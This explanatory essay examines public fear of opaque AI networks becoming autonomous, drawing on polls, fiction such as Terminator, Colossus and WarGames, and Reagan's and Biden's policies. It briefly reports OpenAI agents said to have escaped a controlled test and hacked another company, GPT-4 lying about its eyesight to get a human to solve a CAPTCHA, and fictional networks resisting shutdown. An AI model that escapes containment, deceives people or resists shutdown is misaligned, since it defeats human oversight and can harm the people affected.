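# Fear of AI systems that people cannot understand, and the idea that networks become autonomous

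## What is feared, what cannot be seen, and how widespread the fear is

People fear artificial intelligence (AI) for many reasons, including lost jobs, forged news and surveillance. One fear is different because it is about the machine itself. People worry that a computer system, or a network of them, that they cannot understand will begin to pursue its own aims. This fear combines the fact that modern software is often hard to explain with a suspicion about what such software will become. Many people find the combination fascinating as well as frightening.

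The fear matters outside the cinema because armed forces now use weapons that find and attack targets without a person acting at each step, and voters, officials and soldiers have to judge those weapons. A fear formed elsewhere may make them more careful, but it may also lead them to misjudge the actual weapons. To tell which, we need to know exactly what people cannot see in these systems, what "autonomous" means, and how common the fear is.

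### A written rule and a trained network

Older software mostly runs on rules that a person wrote. A junk e-mail filter, for example, might move a message to the spam folder if the sender is not in the address book and the message has more than two links. If a message from a cousin's new address vanishes, it is possible to find out exactly why. The address was new, the message had three links, and a programmer thought, perhaps wrongly, that this combination was suspicious.

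A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour comes from numbers that a training procedure has adjusted, and not from rules that a person wrote. The smallest example is a network with a single unit, three inputs and three numbers called weights. Suppose the inputs are the count of links in a message, whether the sender is unknown (1 for yes, 0 for no) and whether the message went out at night (again 1 or 0). The network multiplies each input by its weight and adds up the results:

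score = 0.4 × links + 0.7 × unknown sender + 0.9 × night

Any message that scores above 1.5 counts as spam. A message with one link, from an unknown sender, sent at three in the morning scores 0.4 + 0.7 + 0.9 = 2.0 and goes to the spam folder. The same message sent at noon scores 1.1 and reaches the inbox.

The 0.9 came from training; nobody chose it. Training begins with arbitrary weights and runs the network on messages that people have already labelled as spam or not. Each time the network lets spam through, training raises every weight by a small step, here 0.1 times the matching input. Each time the network blocks a good message, training lowers the weights in the same way. Suppose the weights are 0.3, 0.7 and 0.8, and the next example is a piece of spam with one link, from a known sender, at night. Its score is 0.3 + 0 + 0.8 = 1.1, which is too low for the network to block it. The correction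 adds 0.1 to the weights for links and for night, but leaves the weight for unknown senders alone because that input was 0. The weights are now 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9, and the filter runs on these if training stops there. The message would still get through, with a score of 1.3. One correction is seldom enough, and real training repeats the step many times.

A reader can check every step of this on paper, but the arithmetic doesn't show why sending a message at night should be more suspicious than being a stranger. Most of the spam in the sample may have come from another time zone, or the ordinary mail may have come from an office that closes at six. The weight could be 0.9 in either case, but if the office is the explanation, the filter will fail for someone who gets ordinary mail at night, such as a night nurse. This is called opacity, which means that someone can see what a system does but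 not why it does it.

The toy example is easier to understand than a real network because all three of its inputs have names. In a large network, units feed other units through many layers, and most of the numbers in between correspond to nothing that anyone has named. The largest models have many billions of weights. A person with unlimited time could check every multiplication and still learn little about why the model behaves as it does. Interpretability research tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings, and has so far found some of the reasons.

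### Three sources of opacity

"Nobody understands how it works" can mean several things, and what anyone can do about it depends on which is meant. In *How the machine ‘thinks’*, Jenna Burrell (2016) identified three sources of opacity in systems that sort and rank people and messages with real consequences, such as spam filters, fraud detection, search engines and credit scoring.

One source of opacity is secrecy. A company or a state may hide how a system works to protect a product or to stop people from gaming it. Another is lack of technical training, since reading code is a specialist skill that most people affected by a credit score do not have. The third is the size of machine learning models and the way training produces them. A court can order a company to open its files, and a course in statistics can help a reader follow them, but neither removes the opacity that comes from scale.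 Even the engineers who built the model can see every weight and still not understand how it reaches a result.

An outsider usually meets all three barriers to understanding at once and has no way to tell them apart. For example, an army may own a model that picks out vehicles in drone footage. The army classifies the details, the officer who uses the model has never studied statistics, and its makers cannot fully explain why it labelled one truck as a missile launcher and the next as a truck. An inquiry could lift the secrecy and call in experts to make up for the officer's lack of training, but it might still not find out why the model chose that label.

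So even well-informed people find these systems incomprehensible. But that does not mean the systems have a will of their own. The spam filter with its odd weight for night-time, for example, has no aims. Opacity does remove one means of reassurance, because people cannot read the program and confirm that it contains nothing alarming, as anyone could with the written rule.

### Two meanings of autonomy

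Engineers call a system autonomous when it has task autonomy, the capacity to carry out an assigned task without a human acting at each step. A robot vacuum cleaner has it. So does an AI agent, a model that runs in a loop with tools, memory and permissions so that it can take actions, such as booking a flight or rewriting a program overnight, as well as answer questions. In films, the word usually means self-direction, a system's pursuit of aims that nobody assigned to it. Much confusion comes from mixing up the two meanings. Someone reads that a new drone is "fully autonomous", which means that an operator seldom has to control it, and imagines a drone that pursues its own aims.

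Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop a system that they need to correct or stop. It does not require self-direction. For example, two office mail servers might answer each other's out-of-office replies all weekend. They form a networked system, meaning many computers or programs (here only two) that exchange data and act on one another's outputs. Neither server has goals of its own, but by Monday the replies could fill the disk. If a hospital sends its laboratory results through one of the servers and the technician cannot log in, people have lost control on a small scale. Self-direction can also occur without loss of control. A program in a sealed test could start a project that nobody gave it, and a researcher could still switch it off.

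An autonomous weapon is one that, after someone activates it, selects and attacks targets without further human action. This definition requires only task autonomy. People who say they are afraid of autonomous weapons may fear different things. A soldier may fear that the weapon could mistake a tractor for a tank, while a filmgoer may fear that it could turn on the people who made it.

### How many people are afraid

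Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 73% of US adults were concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival", with 38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. A quarter were not so concerned or not concerned at all. The wording makes it easier to report concern, because "could" and "potentially" each allow for a very small chance. People can also be somewhat concerned about something they think unlikely, as most people who buy fire insurance are, so the 73% measures unease more than what people expect to happen.

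Quinnipiac learned more by making people choose. Of those it questioned, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing the harm, even though rogue machines were in the news that month. Even the 33% is hard to interpret, because "autonomous" is ambiguous. Someone who worries that an agent will wipe a hospital's records while carrying out a badly phrased instruction gives the same answer as someone who expects an uprising.

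A much larger survey from the previous winter points the same way. Anthropic (2026), the company that makes the Claude models, had the polling firm YouGov question 51,993 people aged 16 and over in the United States in November and December 2025. Respondents rated their worry about each of 20 possible harms, and anyone at least "somewhat worried" was counted as worried. Job loss worried 64%, people losing the ability to think for themselves 56%, and misinformation 52%. Criminal use, surveillance and terrorism each worried more people than AI "going rogue". Anthropic reports that only these three harms worried a majority and that none worried fewer than a quarter, so between a quarter and a half of respondents were worried about AI going rogue. That is a large share, though well below 73%, and much of the gap may be due to how the two organisations asked.

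The question in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, dated 18 September, comes closest of all the poll questions to self-direction. Most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and they wanted to slow development but not stop it. Politico published a poll the same week in which respondents gave something closer to an estimate. *Americans Are Officially More Scared of AI* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that roughly two-thirds saw at least a "moderate" chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity. That result is harder to attribute to loose wording than Quinnipiac's figure, although "moderate" may mean one in three to one respondent and one in a hundred to another.

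Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, covered an October poll by the Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research. In the poll, 64% of Americans described the pace of AI as "too fast", 27% as "about right" and 8% as "too slow". About eight in ten called it extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control. Nearly the same share wanted the government to protect workers, which suggests that many people hold both the exotic worry about losing control of AI and the ordinary one about work. These questions all concern AI in general; pollsters have asked about weapons separately.

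The annual fear survey by Chapman University in California covers the widest range of dangers. According to Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026), harm from AI to the political process ranked third, behind corrupt government officials and another world war, and harm from AI to the economy ranked seventh. About half of adults fear these effects, according to Chapman's announcement, which Targeted News Service carried. These fears concern what AI does to institutions, and a person can hold them without imagining a machine with intentions.

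AI may have entered the top ten partly because the researchers asked several questions for the first time in 2026. The ranking is also based on the share of adults who report each fear and does not measure how strongly they feel it, so it does not support Tangermann's conclusion that people are more scared of AI than of a loved one's terminal diagnosis. Ashley Wendell Kranjac, a sociologist at Chapman, cautioned in the same article that "the top 10 doesn't tell the full story".

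### What the polls cannot separate

The September and October polls followed a run of alarming news, much of it from the AI companies themselves, which makes it hard to attribute all of this fear to decades of science fiction. Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) reports that OpenAI had disclosed that its agents escaped a controlled test over the summer and hacked into another company's systems. It also reports that a researcher had left Anthropic over the possibility that AI could threaten humanity's existence, and that Evan Hubinger, a scientist at the same company, had put the chance of that happening within a decade at more than 10%. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll that the article describes, an online survey of 1,277 adults, 69% said they had followed news of major AI companies calling for slower development and more oversight. The Express Tribune's *Majority of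 Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) likewise presented that month's finding of a two-thirds majority alongside warnings from industry figures.

A person who told a pollster in late September that AI might escape human control may have been thinking of a film or of Tuesday's newspaper, and no question in these polls distinguishes the two. Oddly, 74% of Quinnipiac's respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, who were among the people giving the warnings. People may believe a warning more readily when it goes against the interest of the person giving it, or they may have already made up their minds.

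There is some evidence for the second possibility. In February 2026, months before the warnings, Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* put the figure at 63%, compared with 64% in October. The questions were not identical, and 16% of Pew's respondents were not sure. Quinnipiac's question about whether AI will do more harm than good in people's daily lives allows a cleaner comparison. HotHardware's *Majority Of Americans Say AI Does More Harm Than Good, Poll Finds* reports that 55% of 1,397 adults expected more harm in the spring, up from 44% a year before. In September the figure was 53%. In the Reuters/Ipsos series, the share who thought AI was having a negative effect on society did rise, from 36% in August to 39% in September, but the margin of error was three points either way, so the change may be chance. Britain looks somewhat different.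 YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported growing concern after a week of such warnings.

According to the American figures, general unease was already widespread by the spring and had risen sharply over the preceding year. These surveys do not show whether the narrower fear of a machine beyond control jumped in September, because Anthropic's list of harms and Quinnipiac's question about survival are too different to compare.

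Some people do mention fiction when they describe their fears. Ron Theusch, a truck driver from rural Minnesota whom the Associated Press interviewed about its October poll, brought up "Terminator", where "the robots came back and killed everybody". "People relate to that," he said, in the version published as Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). But his first concern was his job, and he could picture self-driving trucks running on the interstate day and night.

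Chapman's researchers found that heavy users of AI worry about it less, and Anthropic found the same for every harm on its list. Both findings bear on the idea that people fear what they do not understand. Familiarity may calm people, but it is at least as likely that people who were already calm took up the technology early, and Anthropic leans towards that explanation. Using a chatbot every day is also very different from knowing why it gives the answers it does.

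### How a feeling can distort a judgement

A fear that three-quarters of a country shares may still be accurate. Sentiment distorts a judgement when it makes that judgement less accurate, and it can do so in four ways.

The most obvious error is a wrong probability. Someone who can vividly picture a swarm of drones turning on its own side may think that likelier than the same swarm hitting a school bus by mistake, whatever the record of such systems suggests. People can also underestimate risks, as when someone finds the idea of an uprising so silly that every warning about machines seems silly too. But showing that a probability is wrong requires something to compare it with, and there is no agreed figure for loss of control over advanced AI; Hubinger's 10% is one scientist's estimate.

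People can also be right about how much to fear something but wrong about what makes it dangerous. Suppose an autonomous weapon kills a family in a car because a commander deployed it on a road full of refugees, or because its sensor performs badly in rain. A public that fears the weapon has a will of its own may demand a machine with better morals, which would leave the actual cause uncorrected.

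Insensitivity to evidence is harder for others to spot, because it concerns how a judgement changes rather than what it is at any one moment. The test is to ask what evidence would change the judgement. Someone who is exactly as afraid after a thousand careful trials without an accident is insensitive to evidence, and so is an enthusiast who is exactly as confident after a thousand failures.

A fear can also do damage when every belief behind it is true, by drawing attention away from other harms. Parliaments have limited sitting days and newspapers have limited front pages. If debate about machine takeover fills them, nobody may discuss the software that proposes targets to a tired officer, even if everyone asked would agree that it is dangerous.

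Those who write about the fear of autonomous machines disagree about which of these errors, if any, it leads to. Some argue that the fear rests on a misunderstanding of what machines are, and that people who knew more would be less afraid, or afraid of something else. Others reply that the danger is real, because systems that their own builders cannot explain are acting with less and less supervision and may one day become impossible to stop. A third group distrusts the whole discussion because, in its view, talk of autonomous machines shields the companies, officials and commanders who build, buy and deploy them from blame.

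## Stories of networks that begin to direct themselves

All three groups are arguing about a story that most people know from the cinema. In *The Terminator* (1984), a computer network built to run the American defences decides to exterminate humanity, and robots serve as its troops. The audience never sees the network, and Ron Theusch, the Minnesota truck driver, remembered the film as the one in which robots killed everybody.

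Stories about robots that rebel are older than stories about networks that do. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot", artificial workers made in a factory rise up. A robot has a maker and a body that people can confront and watch, whereas a network has no body and usually no single maker. Engineers put the network together piece by piece for ordinary reasons, and in the stories it starts to act for itself when nobody is looking.

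### The plot in five steps

Arthur C. Clarke's "Dial F for Frankenstein", a short story from the mid-1960s, is about a telephone network that begins to act on its own. One night every telephone in the world rings at once. People who answer hear only a strange noise and assume there is a fault. Satellites had linked the world's telephone exchanges into one system the day before, and a group of telephone engineers wonder whether the two events are connected. One says that the exchanges together now have more switches than a brain has nerve cells, and suggests that the ringing was the cry of something newborn. As they talk, they hear of strange failures in other automatic systems. They consider cutting the satellite links, but it is too late.

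In these stories, people connect more and more machines until the connections pass some threshold. The network becomes conscious, and nobody notices. When people do notice, they try to switch it off and fail. Then it turns on them, although Clarke's network may mean no harm, since the engineers compare it to a baby with the world's machinery for toys.

### What the makers fail to understand

The first step requires only ordinary ignorance, as in E. M. Forster's *The Machine Stops* (1909). People live alone in underground rooms, and a worldwide Machine brings them food, music and one another's faces on a screen. The people who understood the whole Machine died and left full directions, and each of their successors mastered only a portion. Technicians still look after it, but the better each of them knows his own duties, the less he understands his neighbour's. By the end "there was not one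 who understood the monster as a whole". This is close to the opacity that Burrell attributes to scale, except that people once understood the Machine, whereas nobody ever had the missing knowledge about a trained network.

Robert Heinlein's novel *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* (1966) uses the same device as Clarke's story. The authorities who govern a colony on the Moon keep adding hardware to their central computer until it has more artificial nerve cells than a human brain has natural ones, and it wakes up. The narrator, a repairman called Mannie, declines to argue about whether a machine can be self-aware. Neither writer explains why matching the brain's number of parts should matter more than how the parts are arranged. But the number sounds technical, and the characters can't object because none of them can see how the network works.

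Of the steps in these stories, the unnoticed awakening depends most on opacity. Heinlein's computer, which Mannie calls Mike, issues an absurdly large pay cheque to a janitor as a joke. The authorities take it for a fault and send for Mannie. Clarke's telephone users make the same mistake. If people could read a machine's reasons as easily as a written spam rule, they would discover the awakening at once and neither story could continue.

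D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), which became the film *Colossus: The Forbin Project* in 1970, is about a computer that controls the American nuclear arsenal. Its designers seal it inside a mountain so that nobody can tamper with it, which locks them out too. Colossus detects a similar machine in the Soviet Union, and the two begin to exchange messages that no human can follow. The alarmed leaders cut the line. In the film, both machines then launch missiles, and the leaders restore the link too late to stop one of the warheads. From then on, people's inability to understand the machines matters much less, because everyone involved knows that the missiles are what prevent them from turning Colossus off.

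In the last step, writers give a system that nobody could explain a motive that is easy to understand. A soldier from the future explains in *The Terminator* that the defence network was "hooked into everything", became intelligent and came to see all people as a threat, including those on its own side. He mentions no attempt to switch it off. In the sequel, *Terminator 2* (1991), the operators panic and try to pull the plug, and the network starts a nuclear war to save itself. The change makes the network more human, because self-defence is a familiar motive. It also takes the story furthest beyond anything that opacity could justify. Writers supply a motive because a film can't easily end with a villain whose reasons stay unknown.

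### Works that depart from the pattern

Forster's Machine never becomes conscious. Kuno, the rebel of the story, tells his mother that it develops "not on our lines" and would let people die if it could run without them. The narrator instead attributes the Machine's changes to pressures whose origin nobody knows. The Central Committee announces the changes, and people call the result progress. Even the white worms that drag Kuno back underground belong to the Mending Apparatus, which has come to repair a hole he made. When the music and then the beds begin to fail, people complain to the Committee of the Mending Apparatus, which eventually admits that the Apparatus itself needs mending. The Machine kills the people who depend on it by breaking down. They have completely lost control of it, although it has only ever had task autonomy.

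Heinlein's Mike does direct himself, but he becomes Mannie's friend and helps the colonists win their independence. Stanisław Lem imagined something similar in *Golem XIV*. According to Wikipedia's *Artificial intelligence in fiction*, Lem's supercomputer stops helping humans win wars because it considers war illogical, so its disobedience is a problem mainly for the military.

In *WarGames* (1983), the machine does what its programmers designed it to do. The American air defence command, NORAD, runs a computer that simulates nuclear wars and learns from the results. After a drill in which many missile officers refuse to turn their launch keys, officials give the computer control of the missiles. A teenager looking for video games dials into it and starts a game called Global Thermonuclear War. The computer plays to win and cannot distinguish the game from reality. The staff can't unplug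 it, because shutting it down would signal that NORAD had been destroyed and trigger a launch. The teenager and the machine's designer finally set it to play noughts and crosses against itself until it learns that some games have no winner.

*WarGames* has the growing connection and the failed attempt to switch the machine off, but no awakening or revenge. The machine's makers go wrong mainly by removing the officers. Lawrence Lasker, who wrote the film with Walter Parkes, describes its message in MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie ‘WarGames’ Inspired Ronald Reagan’s Cybersecurity Policies* as "don't get humans out of the loop". He recalls that General James Hartinger, the commander at NORAD, liked the message because the Defense Department kept pressing him to take people out of the loop to speed things up.

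The most recent of these networks is the Entity, the villain of *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning* (2023) and *The Final Reckoning* (2025). It began as a weapon and now moves through the world's computers. In the first film, it tricks a submarine's crew into sinking their own vessel by showing them an enemy that isn't there. The characters can't see why the Entity acts and, worse, can no longer trust their screens to show them what it is doing. The governments in the film are reluctant to switch it off because each hopes to own it. In the second film, it takes over the nuclear arsenals one country at a time until the heroes trap it, making this the only story in the group where people defeat a hostile network by confining it.

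### Why frightening stories attract people

Many of these machines start out as something people badly want. Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal surveyed 300 works of fiction and non-fiction for *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019) and found four hopes for intelligent machines, each paired with a corresponding fear.

| Hope | Matching fear |
|---|---|
| Immortality: much longer lives | Inhumanity: losing one's identity |
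| Ease: a life free of work | Obsolescence: becoming redundant |
| Gratification: machines that fulfil one's desires | Alienation: people becoming redundant to each other |
| Dominance: power over others | Uprising: the machines turn against us |

In their account, control connects the two sides of each pair. *Colossus* is the clearest case of dominance and uprising. The president wants a deterrent that no enemy can interfere with, and gets a machine that he can't interfere with either. *The Machine Stops* is mostly about ease and gratification. Kuno's mother, Vashti, has thousands of acquaintances on her screen and thinks visiting her son is a waste of time.

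Dihal explained in a lecture that the hope and the fear are hard to separate because a machine would need humanlike qualities to do everything we hope for, and those qualities would also let it choose not to. For example, a defence network that could outthink the enemy's generals could presumably outthink the generals on its own side too. A writer who wants to make such a machine frightening must therefore make it impressive, and some of the audience will mainly remember how impressive it was. *Is this a game, or is it real?*, a scholarly essay on *WarGames*, quotes Google co-founder Sergey Brin calling the film "a key movie of a generation" for people who went into computing. The film also inspired DEF CON, an annual hacker conference, according to David Scott Lewis, the hacker on whom the writers partly modelled their hero.

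The typology sorts works, though, and does not measure what audiences feel. It also covers robots, talking computers and non-fiction along with networks, so it can't show that networks have a special appeal. Chubb, Reed and Cowling (2022), in *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, offer some support. The 25 scholars they interviewed thought that stories about AI were split between threats and miracle cures and left out everyday uses such as heating a house or watering a lawn. But Chubb and her colleagues built on Cave and Dihal's work, and their interviewees, who study AI, may well have read it too. Experiments are needed to show whether any of these stories changes what people think of real AI.

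### Japanese robots and a different ending

In contrast, the most famous robot in Japanese fiction is on humanity's side. Osamu Tezuka began *Tetsuwan Atomu*, known in English as *Astro Boy*, in 1952. A scientist builds a robot boy to replace his dead son, rejects him because he doesn't grow, and sells him to a circus. A kinder professor rescues him, and the robot spends the series protecting people who often treat robots badly. The scientist understands how the robot works but fails to love him.

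Tezuka himself wrote a Japanese version of the frightening network in *Phoenix: Future* (1967). The last cities lie underground, as in Forster, and computers govern them. Two of the computers quarrel and start a nuclear war.

*Ghost in the Shell*, a comic by Masamune Shirow that Mamoru Oshii filmed in 1995, stays closest to the Western plot and changes only the ending. A government agency's spying program becomes self-aware as it moves through the world's networks. Its makers think it has a bug and try to isolate it. It escapes, asks for political asylum and proposes to merge with the heroine, a policewoman whose body is almost entirely artificial. She accepts. The ending belongs to Cave and Dihal's first pair, because she gains a kind of afterlife in the network but can no longer say that she is the same person.

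These few works show that retaliation is only one way to finish the story, though they do not show that Japanese audiences fear machines less. Japanese debate has included alarm about weapons despite the presence of a friendly robot hero. Bernhard Seidl's chapter on that debate, in Bächle and Bareis's collection *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons* (2025), reproduces a picture of Astro Boy along with an introductory manga whose title is a question about whether the killer robots are coming.

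### Reagan and *WarGames*

Military planners sometimes use fiction on purpose. Bächle and Bareis mention "red teaming", in which invented accounts of the future inform actual decisions. Leaders also encounter stories less formally, and the best-known case began with a film night.

*WarGames* opened on 3 June 1983, and President Ronald Reagan watched it at Camp David the next evening. Lasker had arranged the screening. He told MEL Magazine that the Reagans used to come to dinner at his parents' house, so he telephoned Nancy Reagan's office. Kaplan (2016), in *‘WarGames’ and Cybersecurity’s Debt to a Hollywood Hack*, used interviews and documents from the Reagan Library to reconstruct what followed. The next Wednesday, at a meeting about arms talks, Reagan described the plot to his advisers and 16 members of Congress, then asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff,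 whether something like it could really happen. Vessey told him a week later that "the problem is much worse than you think". On 17 September 1984, after a series of memos and studies, Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 145 on the security of telecommunications and computers.

There is little reason to doubt Reagan's question or Vessey's answer, but it is harder to tell whether the directive would have existed without them. Kaplan explains that Vessey could reply so quickly because a small group of officials and scientists had worried about the problem for more than a decade. One of them, the RAND Corporation engineer Willis Ware, had written about the risks of shared networks in 1967 and later advised the film's screenwriters. When they asked him whether an outsider could really dial into NORAD's computer, he told them that some officers left a port open so that they could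 work from home at weekends. Officials had ignored Ware's warning, but it reached Reagan through the film.

Kaplan is too generous in calling the resulting directive the first national policy on making computers less vulnerable. In *The Potential Impact of National Security Decision Directive (NSDD) 145* (1985), Warren Reed of Congress's audit office referred to 1978 instructions on the security of federal computer systems. His office had also reported in April 1982, more than a year before the film, that federal information systems were still highly vulnerable to abuse.

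A declassified CIA note of 7 September 1983, filed with an early draft titled *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983), records that a member of the National Security Council's staff had convened a group to rewrite a 1977 directive on protecting telecommunications. The group first met on 29 August, less than twelve weeks after Reagan's question. Its draft added computers, as one would expect if the film had prompted the work, but there was another good reason to add them. The White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984), the directive that Reagan eventually signed, begins with advances in microelectronics that had blurred the line between telecommunications and computing. Neither the note nor the early draft mentions the film.

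The directive then nearly left out computers. Later CIA papers show that the agency's deputy director secured a version that covered only communications. In February 1984 the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones, produced a new draft that reportedly brought back everything the CIA had opposed. The president's curiosity may have helped the officials who wrote the directive, but according to Warren Reed they still described getting it issued as "an uphill struggle".

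The film may have had a more direct effect on legislation. Kevin Bankston, a technology lawyer, told MEL Magazine that members of Congress watched clips from *WarGames* at hearings on the first federal laws against hacking and treated it as a realistic picture of the threat. In the same article, Mark Weinberg, a press aide who was at the Camp David screening, insists that films did not shape Reagan's policy on nuclear weapons or the Soviet Union. He may be right without contradicting Kaplan, who writes about computer security.

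There is good evidence that *WarGames* led Reagan to ask a question, and reasonable evidence that the question sped up work on the directive. The evidence does not support the popular claim that the policy began with the film. According to Kaplan, Reagan wanted to know whether someone could break into the military's computers, and the directive deals with interception and unauthorised access. The film is also about a machine that nobody can call off, but that theme left no comparable trace in policy. Lewis credits the film with putting more people back in the loop, but he names no order that did so.

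The film did more good than harm in what it drew attention to. It alerted a president to the real danger of human intruders, which specialists had failed to interest his predecessors in.

### Biden and *Mission: Impossible*

There is much less evidence in Joe Biden's case. He signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. In *Biden signs executive order creating rules for artificial intelligence development*, Boak and O'Brien (2023) mentioned that he had watched *Dead Reckoning* one weekend at Camp David with Bruce Reed, the White House deputy chief of staff. Reed told them that if Biden hadn't already been concerned about AI, "he saw plenty more to worry about", which suggests that Biden was worried before he saw the film. Boak and O'Brien also describe months of preparation, during which Biden's science advisers and his Cabinet each discussed AI at two meetings. Reed said that Biden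 had seen fake pictures of himself and his dog, and had heard software that can imitate a voice from three seconds of recording.

Other outlets soon made much more of the anecdote. Fortune (2023) reported two days later that the Entity had "helped inspire" Biden to sign. The A.V. Club's headline, *Joe Biden apparently started taking AI seriously after watching Mission: Impossible—Dead Reckoning*, went further. In *How "Pop Culture Influencing Policy" Stories Can Be Wildly Exaggerated*, Drezner looked at six such headlines and found that none of the articles added anything about the order to what Boak and O'Brien had reported. Drezner, a political scientist who teaches and writes about popular culture in policymaking, has no obvious reason to play down its influence. He considers the film's role "modest at best", and suspects that the fakes made a greater impression on Biden and the film on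 Reed.

The order's contents fit his reading. It told the Commerce Department to write guidance on labelling and watermarking AI-generated material, which is a response to fakes. It also required leading developers to share safety test results with the government. This provision is the closest to the film, but the order as a whole built on voluntary commitments that technology companies had already made. Nothing in Boak and O'Brien's account corresponds to Reagan's question to Vessey, which officials had to find an answer to.

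## The view that the fear rests on a misunderstanding of machines

Some computer scientists and philosophers think that stories like these have taught people to fear computers as something they are not. The best-known statement of this view comes from Andrew Ng, who helped start the research group Google Brain. He joked in 2015 that he didn't work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason that he didn't worry about overpopulation on Mars.

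Ng's joke is about timing. A crowded Mars is possible, but people would have to land there first, and working on the problem now is probably a waste of time. Someone could make the joke and still accept that a machine might one day turn on its makers. Two years later, Deborah Johnson of the University of Virginia and Mario Verdicchio of the University of Bergamo went further, arguing that much of the fear comes from confusion about what AI is and can ever be.

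### Johnson and Verdicchio's argument

Johnson and Verdicchio, in *AI Anxiety* (2017), traced recent warnings by Bill Gates, Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking that AI could get out of control to three mistakes. One is sociotechnical blindness, which means describing AI as if no people or institutions built, deployed and ran it. A trading program is only lines of code until someone connects it to a stock exchange, and its bids count as bids only because people treat them that way. Johnson and Verdicchio compared AI that keeps operating without people to trading bots that keep dealing when nobody wants to make money and there are no companies behind the shares.

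Another mistake is to confuse a machine's autonomy with a person's. Johnson and Verdicchio (2017), in *Reframing AI Discourse*, point out that a program that prints the first hundred prime numbers needs no help while it runs, yet it isn't autonomous in any interesting sense, because its author fixed every step in advance. A trading program is autonomous if it calculates what to buy from the market data it receives while running, without needing its owner to choose between equally good options. A garden sprinkler that measures the soil is more autonomous than one on a timer, and a robot that can also move around the neighbours' gardens is more autonomous still. These are all examples of task autonomy, but people who don't know how computers work tend to think the machine has free choice and interests of its own.

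The watering robot is unpredictable too, since its owner may not know which garden it is in. Johnson and Verdicchio attribute this to the owner's ignorance of what the robot has sensed, and they think the unpredictability has firm limits. A Roomba robot vacuum will never climb a wall because it lacks the parts. Microsoft's Twitter bot, which picked up racial slurs from users, could surprise its makers only in what it tweeted.

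The third mistake is to jump to the end of a technology's development and skip the steps. Before any superintelligent machine could exist, people would have to decide what research to pay for, what hardware to connect and where to install the result. The whole argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A program affects the world only as part of a system in which people build it, connect it to equipment, run it and give its outputs a meaning.
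2. Autonomy in a machine means that it settles its course of action as it runs, without human help. This does not give it free will or interests.
3. People would have to make many decisions before a more dangerous machine existed, so the nature of computing does not make such a machine inevitable.
4. The usual fear is of a machine that acts without people, has its own interests and will arrive whatever anyone decides.
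5. The usual fear is therefore misdirected, and its proper target is the people who design, test and install AI.

Johnson and Verdicchio's main example is a chess-playing robot imagined by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. The robot's goal does not penalize murder, so Omohundro expected it to kill anyone who tried to unplug it. He also expected it to break into computers and rob banks to get money for chess books. Johnson and Verdicchio object that someone would have had to give the robot a knife, an arm that can stab, and a sensor that can locate a person's vital organs, since chess requires none of these.

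*AI Anxiety* still warns that the promised benefits of AI may tempt people to release systems without adequate limits, that these systems can escape human control, and that they will become harder to switch off as people come to depend on them. The paper considers this already a real possibility for some systems. It also predicts that developers will build AI that serves some people's interests and not others', and it advises people to "follow the humans".

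Johnson and Verdicchio accept that people can lose control of AI systems, but reject the idea that the systems direct themselves. They criticize people less for being too afraid than for having the wrong cause in mind. This is why they approve of a 2015 open letter against autonomous weapons, which warned of the harm such weapons could do in the wrong hands. Even if a drone selects its own targets, someone decides when and in what conditions to launch it.

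### Who holds the view now

Ng still rejects the warnings of extinction. In 2023 he put the chance that AI would cause human extinction at roughly one in 10 million over a century. In September he told Bloomberg TV that the warnings were "much more science fiction than science", and accused the industry of stoking them for its own benefit (Constantin, 2026, *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*). Unlike Johnson and Verdicchio, he argues that people have the probability wrong. *AI as Social Technology* (2026), by Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi for the Knight First Amendment Institute, also blames fiction, tracing the debate to Vernor Vinge's essays and novels of the 1990s about machines that rapidly become superintelligent and have goals of their own. But an idea that begins in fiction can still be right, as Forster's was when he described people talking to one another's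 faces on screens in 1909.

Other writers extend the complaint about "autonomy" to other words used to describe AI. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, objects to calling a chatbot's false statements "hallucinations", because the model predicts likely text the same way when the statement is true. The Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Can't Really 'Go Rogue'* (2026) quotes guidance from the Associated Press that AI systems "do not think, feel, want, or understand". Its columnist, Anika Collier Navaroli, compares the agents in recent news stories to a young relative who got onto a hotel's Wi-Fi after learning on an earlier holiday how such passwords worked. The child, she writes, just had "good pattern-recognition skills and a ton of motivation". The comparison fits poorly with the Associated Press guidance, which says that AI systems do not want anything, and a hotel with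 many such guests would still have a security problem.

Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) gives a better example of a story that leaves out the people involved. The historian Yuval Noah Harari told television audiences that OpenAI's GPT-4, unable to solve a visual puzzle meant to keep out robots, went to a website, hired a human worker and lied about having poor eyesight. In his version, OpenAI sets the test and the model does everything else. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center ran the experiment, and the article, which draws on their transcripts, calls Harari's account "wildly misleading".

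The most philosophical recent version of this view is *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue* (2026), by Ken Archer, who works on responsible AI at Microsoft, and Nobel Suhendra, a student at Oxford. They argue that a machine can't be both intelligent enough to overpower humanity and so literal that it ruins everyone by carrying out a harmless request. A truly general intelligence would notice that the plan had become absurd and ask what the request meant. They argue that today's language models can't do this and only extend a plot that someone else has begun. In their view, a model that appears to go rogue has reached the limit of its generality.

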